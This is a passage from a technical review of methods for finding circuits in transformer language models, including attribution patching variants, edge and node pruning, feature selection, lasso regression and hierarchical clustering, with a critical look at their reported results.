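| Five steps ending at the clean value: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.6 |
| The whole path | average 1/3 | −1 |

The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If patching changes a from 0.5 to 5, the slope at 0.5 predicts a rise of 4.5, but the output rises by only 0.5.

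### Averaging gradients between two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses this averaging in a method called EAP-IG. If x and x′ are the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1…m) ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

The model runs on m blends of the two prompts, the last of which is the clean prompt. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. The default is m = 5, with the same spacing as the −0.6 row of the table. Because the blending happens at the input, an activation deep in the model may not move in a straight line between its two values, so even very small steps would not guarantee the exact answer.

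EAP-IG also makes it possible to score edges with the KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence compares the unpatched model's predictions with themselves, so both it and its gradient are zero, and EAP would score every edge zero. The gradient is not zero on the blended prompts that EAP-IG uses.

The evidence comes from six tasks on GPT-2 small, including indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, subject-verb agreement and naming the country that a capital belongs to. Each circuit was scored on faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that it recovers on its own. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On the capitals task, its faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size.

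On subject-verb agreement, EAP failed completely for circuits of fewer than 1,000 edges. It gave a low score to the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP, which the task depends on, and it selected many attention heads without any of their inputs. Removing such disconnected parts left its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

On the indirect-object task, when both methods used the logit difference, their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon exceeded 0.8. Measuring agreement with the hand-found circuit did not reveal this problem, since the smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of zero.

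The measurements only partly support the explanation suggested by the toy example, that EAP-IG works because its estimates are more accurate. Its scores correlated better with real patching scores than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but its errors were not consistently smaller. It ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP and did better mainly among the top 50 or so. Whether a circuit works seems to depend on a few edges near the top, so a method can find a good circuit even if it is poor at estimating effects in general.

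The intermediate steps in EAP-IG may also matter less than its name implies. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of the six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the gradient somewhere other than the clean prompt.

The advantage over EAP also appeared in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. In these models, testing the finished circuits replaced scoring the edges as the slowest step, which limited the tests to 100 examples per task.

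### Looking for what the gradient missed

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use attribution patching to estimate each node's effect, then check the estimates by patching nodes one at a time, starting with the largest estimated effect. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, so patching all of them is impractical, but patching the first thousand is easy.

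This procedure wastes only one run on each overrated node, but it may never test an underrated one. The Google DeepMind team therefore looked for the causes of underestimates and found two.

Saturated attention is one case where gradient estimates fail. When only one key changes, the weight a head gives to that position is a sigmoid function of its score, which is nearly flat at both ends. If the score falls from 8 to 0, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, but the slope at 8 predicts a drop of only 0.003. The estimate is too small by a factor of almost 200, and the error is worst for heads whose attention is most concentrated.

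The repair is to compute this step exactly. For each patched query or key, the program recalculates the attention weights and multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to the weights:

Σ_k (A′_k − A_k) · ∂L/∂A_k,

where A_k and A′_k are the weights on position k before and after patching. Only the rest of the model remains a linear approximation. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

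The other cause is cancellation, which occurs because a node can raise the score directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. A 10% error in the indirect effect, from −9 to −9.9, shrinks the estimated total to 0.1.

To counter this, their method GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the score rises from 0.1 to about 0.38. This is still below the true value but may be enough to move the node up the list.

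Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching already beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of nodes. For attention nodes, most of the further improvement came from recalculating the attention weights.

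In the 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop recovered a few neurons with large effects that plain attribution patching had missed. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have occurred between indirect paths. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, and the benefit of GradDrop shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend GradDrop only for single pairs of prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons averaged over many prompts.

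AtP* can still miss nodes, so the AtP* paper also estimates how large a missed effect could be. It sets aside the 1,024 highest-ranked nodes and patches random subsets of the rest. For each of these remaining nodes, it compares the average effect of subsets that include the node with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then turns the differences into an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

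This check is valuable because most fast methods provide no information about what they discarded. But it assumes that the effects of separate nodes roughly add up. If either of two backup heads can do the job alone, damage appears only when a subset includes both. If each node is in 3% of the subsets, the higher of the two candidate rates, the test would attribute to each head only about 3% of their joint effect.

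### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the three passes but replace the gradient. Their method, relevance patching, borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The score is

(n′ − n) · ρ,

where ρ is a coefficient that the program obtains by running the backward pass with different rules. It treats attention weights and the divisors in normalisation as constants, much as attribution graphs do. Where two signals multiply each other, each gets half the credit. For activation functions, it uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope.

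In the toy example, the last rule correctly estimates the effect of patching a from 3 to 0. At a = 3, the output of min(a, 1) is 1, so the ratio is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1. The ratio works here because it is the slope of the straight line from zero to the clean value, and the patch ends at zero. If patching lowered a only to 1.5, the output would not change, but the ratio would give an estimate of −0.5. The ordinary gradient would correctly give zero.

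Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, the largest being Qwen2-7B. They measured how well each set of estimates correlated with the results of real patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

A difference in unit size helps reconcile the 0.006 with Kramár and colleagues' good results. They scored single neurons and the parts of single heads, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched a layer's whole output at one position. That larger change passes through more of the model's curvature, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate, so relevance patching is most useful for coarse units. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not include AtP* in their comparison.

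In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, relevance patching found circuits of sparse-autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement. These circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took a fraction of the compute. However, relevance patching needs suitable rules chosen for each model architecture, while ordinary gradients work on any model without modification.

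### Screening before pruning

A quick score can also shorten a slower search. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combine EAP with Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Their method, HAP, works as follows:

1. Score all edges with EAP.
2. Discard the low-scoring edges, using a generous threshold.
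3. Convert the remaining scores into starting values for Edge Pruning.
4. Run Edge Pruning on the edges that are left.

They compared the three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with each circuit leaving out about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
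| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, and its circuit was nearly as good. Screening took only 4 of HAP's 1,579 seconds, so making it faster would barely shorten the run.

The screening threshold matters most for the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. When EAP alone selected a small circuit, it dropped some of these heads because their individual scores were low. HAP kept all four S-inhibition heads from the hand-found circuit because it used EAP only to remove the lowest-scoring edges, then used Edge Pruning to choose among the rest.

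A generous threshold keeps edges with small scores, but it can still remove an edge whose score is zero because of saturation, and the second stage cannot restore it. Gu and colleagues did not tune the threshold, and they tested only this task and model. Whether the saving carries over to models with billions of parameters is unknown.

### Choosing features before interpreting them

With learned features, the most expensive step can be working out what each feature means after the search. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses a language model to write and check the descriptions, at about 2.35 cents per feature. Indirect-object prompts activate an average of 4,188 features in the cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, so describing all the features for one prompt would cost about $98, compared with $2.35 for 100 features.

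PIE therefore selects features first. It gives a feature f at token position t the score

S(f, t) = Σ_s Δa_f(t) (W_f^(s) · ∇_(s,t) m).

Here Δa_f(t) is the feature's activation on the clean prompt minus its activation on the corrupted one, W_f^(s) is the vector it writes at site s, and ∇_(s,t) m is the gradient of the task score m at that site. This is attribution patching summed over the sites a cross-layer feature writes to. PIE keeps the K features with the largest absolute scores on each prompt, counting a feature once for every position where it is active.

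Ranking features separately can go wrong when they work together. Chen and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call synergy. If R is the amount of task performance that a set of features restores, the synergy of b and c is

Syn(b, c) = R({b, c}) − R({b}) − R({c}).

In an AND gate, neither feature has any effect without the other. In an OR gate, either one is enough:

| Relationship | R(b) | R(c) | R(both) | Synergy |
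|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A gradient can miss an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which prompt it is computed on. Suppose an AND gate outputs b × c, and both features are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope for b is c, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt but 1 on the clean one, so each feature gets full credit only on the clean prompt. An OR gate outputs b + c − bc, so the slope for b is 1 − c, which is 1 on the corrupted prompt but 0 on the clean one. A gradient from the clean prompt therefore misses features that can replace each other, much as ablating one component at a time misses backup heads.

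PIE uses synergy to reconsider the features near the cutoff. It pairs each one with eight features it has already selected, takes the median synergy and divides it by the partners' median individual effect. If the result is positive, PIE adds three times that value to the feature's standardised attribution score. This step tests features singly and in pairs, so it takes more compute than the single backward pass that produces the basic score.

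Using the median makes this a poor detector of strict AND gates. If a feature works with exactly one partner, at least seven of its eight synergies are zero, so the median is zero too. A feature gains only if it has positive synergy with at least four of the eight. The correction therefore favours features that support much of the selected set.

One feature that it recovered in Llama-3.2-1B responds to tokens beginning with J. This feature had positive synergy with a later feature for given names, and negative synergy with one for "Jacob", which duplicates part of its information. Chen and colleagues infer that the J feature strengthens the model's recognition of names. That is plausible, but synergy measures only the pair's joint effect on the output. The synergy would be the same if the two features acted on the output separately and the interaction happened later.

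Chen and colleagues tested the method on indirect objects and on completing the documentation of Python functions. Even with 200 features, the circuits recovered only about half of the performance on the indirect-object task:

| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, basic score | Llama-3.2-1B, with synergy | Gemma-2-2B, basic score | Gemma-2-2B, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
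| 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These faithfulness scores are averages, and results for single prompts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for Gemma at 200 features. Explaining most of the behaviour takes hundreds of features, so a set small enough for a person to read leaves much of it unexplained.

Synergy helps only when the feature budget is very small. With 50 features, it lowered the KL divergence to about what the basic score reached with 75, so a third fewer features would need descriptions. With 100, the best of 30 settings in a separate tuning experiment lowered the divergence by only 0.001, from 1.140. With 200, the difference disappeared.

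They also compared the basic score with patching each feature separately. On Gemma, patching was as good as the synergy version at 50 features, with a KL divergence of 0.81 against 0.82, but it hardly improved after that. At 200 features, its KL divergence was 0.76, against 0.52 for the synergy version. Only about 185 features per prompt had a measurable effect when patched alone, so patching could not rank the rest, while the gradient still could. A version of relevance patching adapted to transcoders had about the same KL divergence as the basic score, but lower faithfulness at small budgets.

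Chen and colleagues also report that random selection needs about 4,000 features to match 100 chosen by PIE, and call this a 40-fold compression. For Llama, 4,000 is nearly all the active features, so the figure mostly shows that a random set fails until it includes almost everything. Choosing the most active features is a fairer baseline. With 100 features on Llama, this baseline gave a KL divergence of 1.52, compared with 1.13 for the basic score.

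Small budgets can also remove parts of the mechanism that a reader would want to see. In the prompt "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one feature responds to the "and" between the names. PIE kept this feature with a budget of 100 but dropped it with a budget of 50.

### Regression on recorded activations

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without gradients as well as interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many prompts and asks which earlier components best predict each later one. If X is the table of activations, with a row for each component and a column for each prompt, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

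‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero, a standard technique called the lasso. Coefficients may only run from earlier components to later ones, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge. The model needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits. They measured structural error, the number of edges that a method wrongly adds or misses. Over 17 tasks, the averages were:

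| Method | Structural error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |

CircuitLasso was about three times as fast as EAP-IG and almost as accurate. A nonlinear version lowered the error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

These errors are large for circuits of this size. The 16 synthetic tasks have an average of 3.3 true edges, so a method that returned no edges would have an average error of 3.3. CircuitLasso's error was about 2.4 and EAP-IG's was about 2.2. Most of the mistakes were missed edges. On average, CircuitLasso found 1.4 of the true edges and EAP-IG found 1.7. Being nearly as accurate as EAP-IG is therefore a modest achievement on these tasks.

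The method is most attractive for learned features, where there are too many pairs to test. Yin and colleagues fitted regressions between the sparse-autoencoder features of consecutive layers in GPT-2 small. With 32,768 features per layer, each regression has about a billion possible coefficients. They had 8,551 sentences, so each feature had nearly four times as many possible predictors as observations. The result depends heavily on the assumption that few connections matter.

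They also used models with up to 9 billion parameters to stop a classifier from using gender when it predicts a person's profession from a biography. They ranked the features of a single layer by how well they predicted the answer, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method that uses interventions, and the resulting classifier was slightly more accurate. But ranking the features of one layer does not produce a circuit, so the experiment provides little evidence about extracting one from a model of that size.

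A regression can show that two features vary together, but not whether one influences the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both concepts. Their procedure makes such links more likely because it averages each feature's activation over the whole sentence, so two features that respond to different words can appear to be active together.

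Common causes create the same problem. Suppose a feature in layer 10 writes to the residual stream, and one feature in layer 11 and another in layer 12 both read it. A regression that predicts layer 12 from layer 11 alone will draw an edge between the two later features, even though changing the layer 11 feature would not change the layer 12 feature. Including layer 10 as a predictor might remove this edge, but the residual stream also carries information that no recorded feature represents.

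Yin and colleagues accept that their coefficients are not causal effects, and describe the result as a map of dependencies. They checked the selected features by ablation and found the circuits about as faithful as those from the intervention-based method. This finding supports the choice of features more than the edges between them. Testing the edge from hunger to "-self" would require patching the layer-11 feature and seeing whether the layer-12 feature changes.

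## Deciding on large parts first and then on their contents

Scoring parts one at a time is fast, but it can miss how they work together. Researchers can instead attach an adjustable gate to every part and use gradient descent to open and close all the gates together while the model performs the task. If the gates cover large parts as well as small ones, closing the gate on a large part can settle thousands of smaller decisions. Hierarchical searches go further by looking inside a group only after accepting it.

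### A trainable gate for every edge

Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning in 2024. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each edge, from component j to component i, a gate z_ji between 0 and 1. Component i then computes

y_i = f_i( Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) y′_j ] ),

where y_j is the output of j on the clean prompt and y′_j its output on the corrupted one. An open gate passes on the clean output, and a closed gate passes on the corrupted one. A half-open gate passes on a mixture, so a small change in the gate makes a small change in the prediction, which gradient descent needs.

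The loss includes a penalty for open gates, because if it measured only how well the circuit matches the model, every gate could stay open. A count of open gates has no useful gradient, so Edge Pruning makes each gate random. It draws a value between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many gates land exactly on 0 or 1. A trainable parameter, log α, shifts these probabilities. The probability that a gate is not fully closed is about σ(log α + 1.6), where σ is the sigmoid function, so it changes smoothly with log α.

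On GPT-2 small, training takes 3,000 steps, and the target sparsity rises over the first 2,500. The program then rounds every gate to 0 or 1, searching for the threshold at which the share of gates kept equals the average gate value. Rounding replaces the mixtures with all-or-nothing choices, so the circuit's performance must be measured after rounding.

Bhaskar and colleagues designed their method to choose single edges, but training had difficulty reaching high sparsity with edge gates alone. They therefore added a gate for each node, so that an edge stays in the circuit only if its own gate and its source node's gate are both open. Closing the node gate of a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small removes all 409 of its outgoing edges.

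One comparison of methods used an indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates and 200 training examples, and removed about 96.6% of the edges. Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC took more than five hours, and edge attribution patching took 21 seconds.

The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs. The program therefore has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping a single running sum. For CodeLlama-13B, each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

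The task there was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With written instructions, the full model answered 82.0% of prompts correctly and a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.3%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 89.3% correctly and a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.3%. Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges. They gave the same answer as the model on only 90.0% and 91.3% of prompts, respectively, so they differ from it more often than the small gaps in accuracy suggest.

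The two circuits share 653 edges, or 35% of all the edges that appear in either one, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model handles both kinds of prompt with much the same mechanism. On GPT-2 small, circuits found for the same task with different random seeds shared between about 42% and 72% of their edges by the same measure. Some of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits could therefore come from the random seed rather than the prompts.

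A thousand edges are also hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit, where one head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a later head attends from the next value back to the operator. They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression.

### One ranking for every circuit size

Edge Pruning trains its gates for one target sparsity, so a circuit of a different size requires another run. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out, this is a general drawback of learned masks, which can also be unstable in training and need a lot of tuning. Their method, MAttr, learns one ranking for all sizes. Each part has a score S_i, and each training step picks a random budget k, here the number of parts to keep. The gates are

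σ(S_i + c_k),

with the constant c_k set so that they add up to k.

For three parts with scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of one gives gates of about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of two gives 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. A larger budget opens every gate further but does not change their order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method needs no sparsity penalty or random gates. Training older types of mask separately at each size took about 50 times as much computation.

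MAttr leads the MIB benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. MAttr's circuits therefore exaggerate the model's behaviour, which MAttr encourages by training for the largest possible logit difference.

### Gates for blocks, heads and neurons

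*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) places gates on nodes instead of edges, at several levels at once. In GPT-2 small, each layer has a gate for the attention block, the MLP block, and each of 12 heads, 768 attention neurons, 3,072 hidden MLP neurons and 768 MLP output neurons. That makes 4,622 gates per layer and about 55,000 in total.

There are more gates than the model's 32,491 edges, but they take far less memory. A gated node sends the same output to every later component, so the program can keep the residual stream as a single sum. The number of gates also grows more slowly than the number of edges as models get larger. Counted the same way, Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, needs about 722,000 gates. A graph of its heads and MLPs has about 1.6 million edges and still doesn't separate individual neurons.

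Training minimises

L = (1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ_i P(m_i ≠ 0),

L_task = max(0, d − (logit_y − logit_y′)),

where m_i is a gate and L_faith is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit. L_task penalises the circuit unless the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by at least a margin d. The last term is the expected number of gates that are not fully closed. The program normalises the penalty within each level, since the thousands of neuron gates would otherwise swamp the few block gates. The weight λ is usually between 0.7 and 0.95.

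After training, a gate stays open if it is more likely than not to be nonzero. A further rule then makes the levels consistent by closing every gate inside a block whose own gate is closed.

On GPT-2 small, this removed many more heads and MLP blocks than Edge Pruning:

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
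| Indirect objects | Node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | Node pruning | 77.8% | 75.0% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-than | Node pruning | 93.8% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The circuits have fewer nodes but not always fewer edges, although the edge counts assume the worst case, in which every remaining node connects to every later one. On two of the three tasks, they reproduce the model's predictions less closely, though accuracy barely changes. The margin term may contribute to this. On the indirect object task, the node circuit's logit difference was 5.01, compared with 3.62 for the Edge Pruning circuit, which matched the model more closely overall.

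Haider and colleagues also report that node pruning removes most MLP neurons, while the other methods remove almost none. This difference is mostly due to the choice of units, since Edge Pruning has no gates for removing individual neurons.

The greater-than circuit keeps only nine heads and six MLP blocks. It agrees well with earlier work, since the six blocks include the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which Hanna and colleagues had identified by hand.

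Node pruning took 350 seconds and used 6.3 GB of memory on GPT-2 small, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. Edge attribution patching was faster, at 21 seconds, but used 72.8 GB because the implementation loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Smaller batches should reduce that figure, so it is a poor measure of how much memory the method needs.

Haider and colleagues then ran node pruning on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. On the indirect-object task, pruning kept 92 of the model's 1,024 heads and 23 of its 32 MLP blocks. On the gendered-pronoun task, it removed all attention from 24 of the 32 layers. They report that the pruned circuits still agree closely with the full model.

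The indirect-object circuit also keeps about 94,000 of the model's 458,752 hidden MLP neurons. The 200-neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement had to preserve only one logit difference, while node pruning is meant to match the whole prediction. Node pruning on a model of this size is useful for finding the layers that matter, but a circuit of 94,000 neurons is too large for a person to interpret without a further search.

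### What a closed block can hide

Closing one MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B also closes the gates of its 14,336 hidden and 4,096 output neurons. In node pruning, this simplifies the circuit but doesn't shorten training, because all the gates train together and the full model runs at every step. A search that chose blocks first and never looked inside the rejected ones would also save computation, but it couldn't restore a block it had rejected by mistake.

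Joint training has a milder form of the same problem. When a block's gate is at zero, nothing inside the block can affect the output, so the gates inside get no gradient from the task. The gates are random, so a closed block occasionally reopens, but this becomes rarer as its probability of opening falls. Training may therefore never find the few useful neurons in a block that looks useless early on.

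The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small gives some reason for concern. Node pruning removed all attention from layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, including head 6 in layer 8, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) lists among the S-inhibition heads. The circuit still reached 95.8% accuracy, so other parts must have been enough for the task. Alternatively, the corrupted prompts may have repeated a name in the same position as the clean ones, in which case swapping this head's output might change little. In either case, someone who relied on this circuit to explain the full model would miss a head that takes part in the computation.

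A different problem appears in the greater-than circuit for GPT-2 XL, a larger, 48-layer version of the model. Node pruning removed all attention from 44 layers and kept all 25 heads in each of the other four. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. It is localised by layer, but it would be surprising if all 100 heads were necessary when nine were enough in the small model. More likely, removing whole attention blocks satisfied the sparsity penalty, and training never separated the necessary heads from the unnecessary ones in the remaining blocks.

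*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the effect of patching a group is the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term, such as the synergy between two features, for every subset of two or more members. A group can therefore look unimportant even when its members matter. Its members can have large effects that cancel, such as +5 and −4, so that the group ranks below one containing a single part with an effect of +2. The members can also matter only in combination with something outside the group.

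Grouping can also reveal two heads that back each other up, which tests of individual heads miss. Testing a block that contains both heads will find them, but if they are in different blocks, both blocks will look dispensable.

A large group of components can have a smaller effect than some of its parts. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads lowered the indirect-object score by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the circuit found by hand lowered it by about 4.7. A small effect from a group therefore doesn't guarantee that all its parts have small effects.

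Backup heads also distort the ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the primary name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups. Under the usual patching, the backups scored 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14. When the researchers also held random selections of later components at their clean values, so that those components could not compensate, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

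*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. It proposes removing the main parts first and then measuring how much each remaining part's effect grows. A hierarchical search could apply the same check to the groups it has rejected.

### Searching through clusters of features

Layers and blocks are convenient groups, but nothing guarantees that their contents work together. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction*, published in January 2026, proposes forming groups from the connections between learned features. Uddin and colleagues call the method Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition (HAGD). It has four stages:

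1. Train an auxiliary network on 100 million tokens of text to express each layer's activations as sparse features. There are eight features per dimension, so the largest model, Llama-70B, has 65,536 in each layer. Then build an attribution graph in which the edge from feature i to feature j has the weight (∂f_j/∂f_i) · f_i.
2. Group strongly connected features into clusters, then group the clusters into larger ones, until only a coarse graph remains.
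3. Start from the coarse graph and let a second network predict which clusters belong to the circuit. Open those clusters, and repeat the prediction one level down.
4. Test the resulting circuit by removing its features one at a time and by running it alone.

The grouping uses spectral clustering. If A is the matrix of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight, the program computes

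L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and finds the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Nodes with strong connections tend to have similar entries in these vectors, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them.

The second network is a graph neural network. It repeatedly combines each node's description with a weighted average of its neighbours' descriptions, then outputs a probability that the node belongs to the circuit. Training it requires examples of correct circuits, which Uddin and colleagues obtain from exhaustive search on small models or from experts.

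They tested the method on models from GPT-2 to Llama-70B. The main task is modular arithmetic, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Preservation is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's:

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Preservation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 341 | 0.97 | 180 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71 | 623 | 0.94 | 420 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 0.91 | 1,260 |
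| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 2,534 | 0.89 | 2,840 |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 | 4,520 |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 0.82 | 28,400 |

On language tasks, the circuits were larger and less accurate. Preservation ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 0.81 to 0.88 on factual questions. The largest circuit had 734 nodes.

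### Do the claims hold up?

HAGD is the only method described so far that has reportedly extracted a circuit of features from a 70-billion-parameter language model, but there are good reasons to doubt these results.

The hierarchy saves less work than the paper suggests. Spectral clustering needs the matrix of edge weights, so the program has to build the graph before it can group anything. Llama-70B has 80 layers and 339 billion possible edges between neighbouring layers alone. Nearly all of these can be ignored because only active features matter on a given prompt, but that saving comes from the sparsity of the features, while the hierarchy reduces only the decisions made after the graph is built.

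The proof that the search takes on the order of n² log n steps contains an error. It counts b log_b n decisions, from b clusters at each of log_b n levels, and then equates this with a quantity of order n. For a million features and b = 10, b log_b n is just 60. The count also assumes that the search follows a single branch. An order-n count can be justified correctly, since a complete hierarchy has fewer than nb/(b − 1) clusters and features in total, and even a search that opens everything makes on the order of n decisions. But the n² in the result comes from checking edges, which the hierarchy does not reduce, and the 2ⁿ used for comparison describes a search that nobody runs.

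Uddin and colleagues list as a baseline an exhaustive search that found a 47-node circuit in GPT-2 Small in 14,400 seconds. Even at a million circuits per second, that is only enough time to test every subset of a 33-node graph, so the baseline can't have tested every possible circuit. This also raises the question of where the second network's training examples came from.

The circuits often fail the paper's own standard for sufficiency, a preservation above 0.9. Only the circuits from the three smallest models pass on modular arithmetic, and no circuit passes on any language task. Even the passing values are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the full models' accuracies. If a full model is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, a circuit that guesses at random is right 50% of the time and so has a preservation of 0.83, about the same as the reported values for WinoGrande.

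Several other numbers conflict:

- The Llama-70B run takes 28,400 seconds in one table, or 7.9 hours, and 28.4 hours in another. For the two smallest model sizes, the tables agree exactly, so one of the Llama figures may be in the wrong unit.
- Removing the hierarchy changes the running time to 0.3 times the original, which would make the method faster without it. The text describes the opposite. The column would make sense if it showed speed instead of time.
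- The overlap between the Llama-7B and Llama-70B circuits for modular arithmetic is 0.82, defined as the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. With 3,412 edges in one and 8,923 in the other, the overlap can't exceed 0.38 if each edge matches at most one other.

The explanation of what the circuits do also has a problem. Earlier research found that small transformers can do modular arithmetic by combining waves of different frequencies. Uddin and colleagues report the same pattern "at frequencies corresponding to divisors of 113". But 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113. A wave that repeats 113 times over 113 whole numbers has the same value at all of them, so the only useful frequency is 1.

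The method also has gaps. Uddin and colleagues call their auxiliary networks cross-layer transcoders, but their formulas train each one to reconstruct a layer's own hidden state, as a sparse autoencoder does. Attribution weights can be negative, and the normalisation in the clustering formula breaks down if a node's total weight is zero or less. The paper does not explain how the program avoids this. The circuits also leave out attention, which Uddin and colleagues acknowledge makes them incomplete. Adding a and b requires attention to bring together information from two positions, and finding what a pronoun refers to depends on attention even more heavily.

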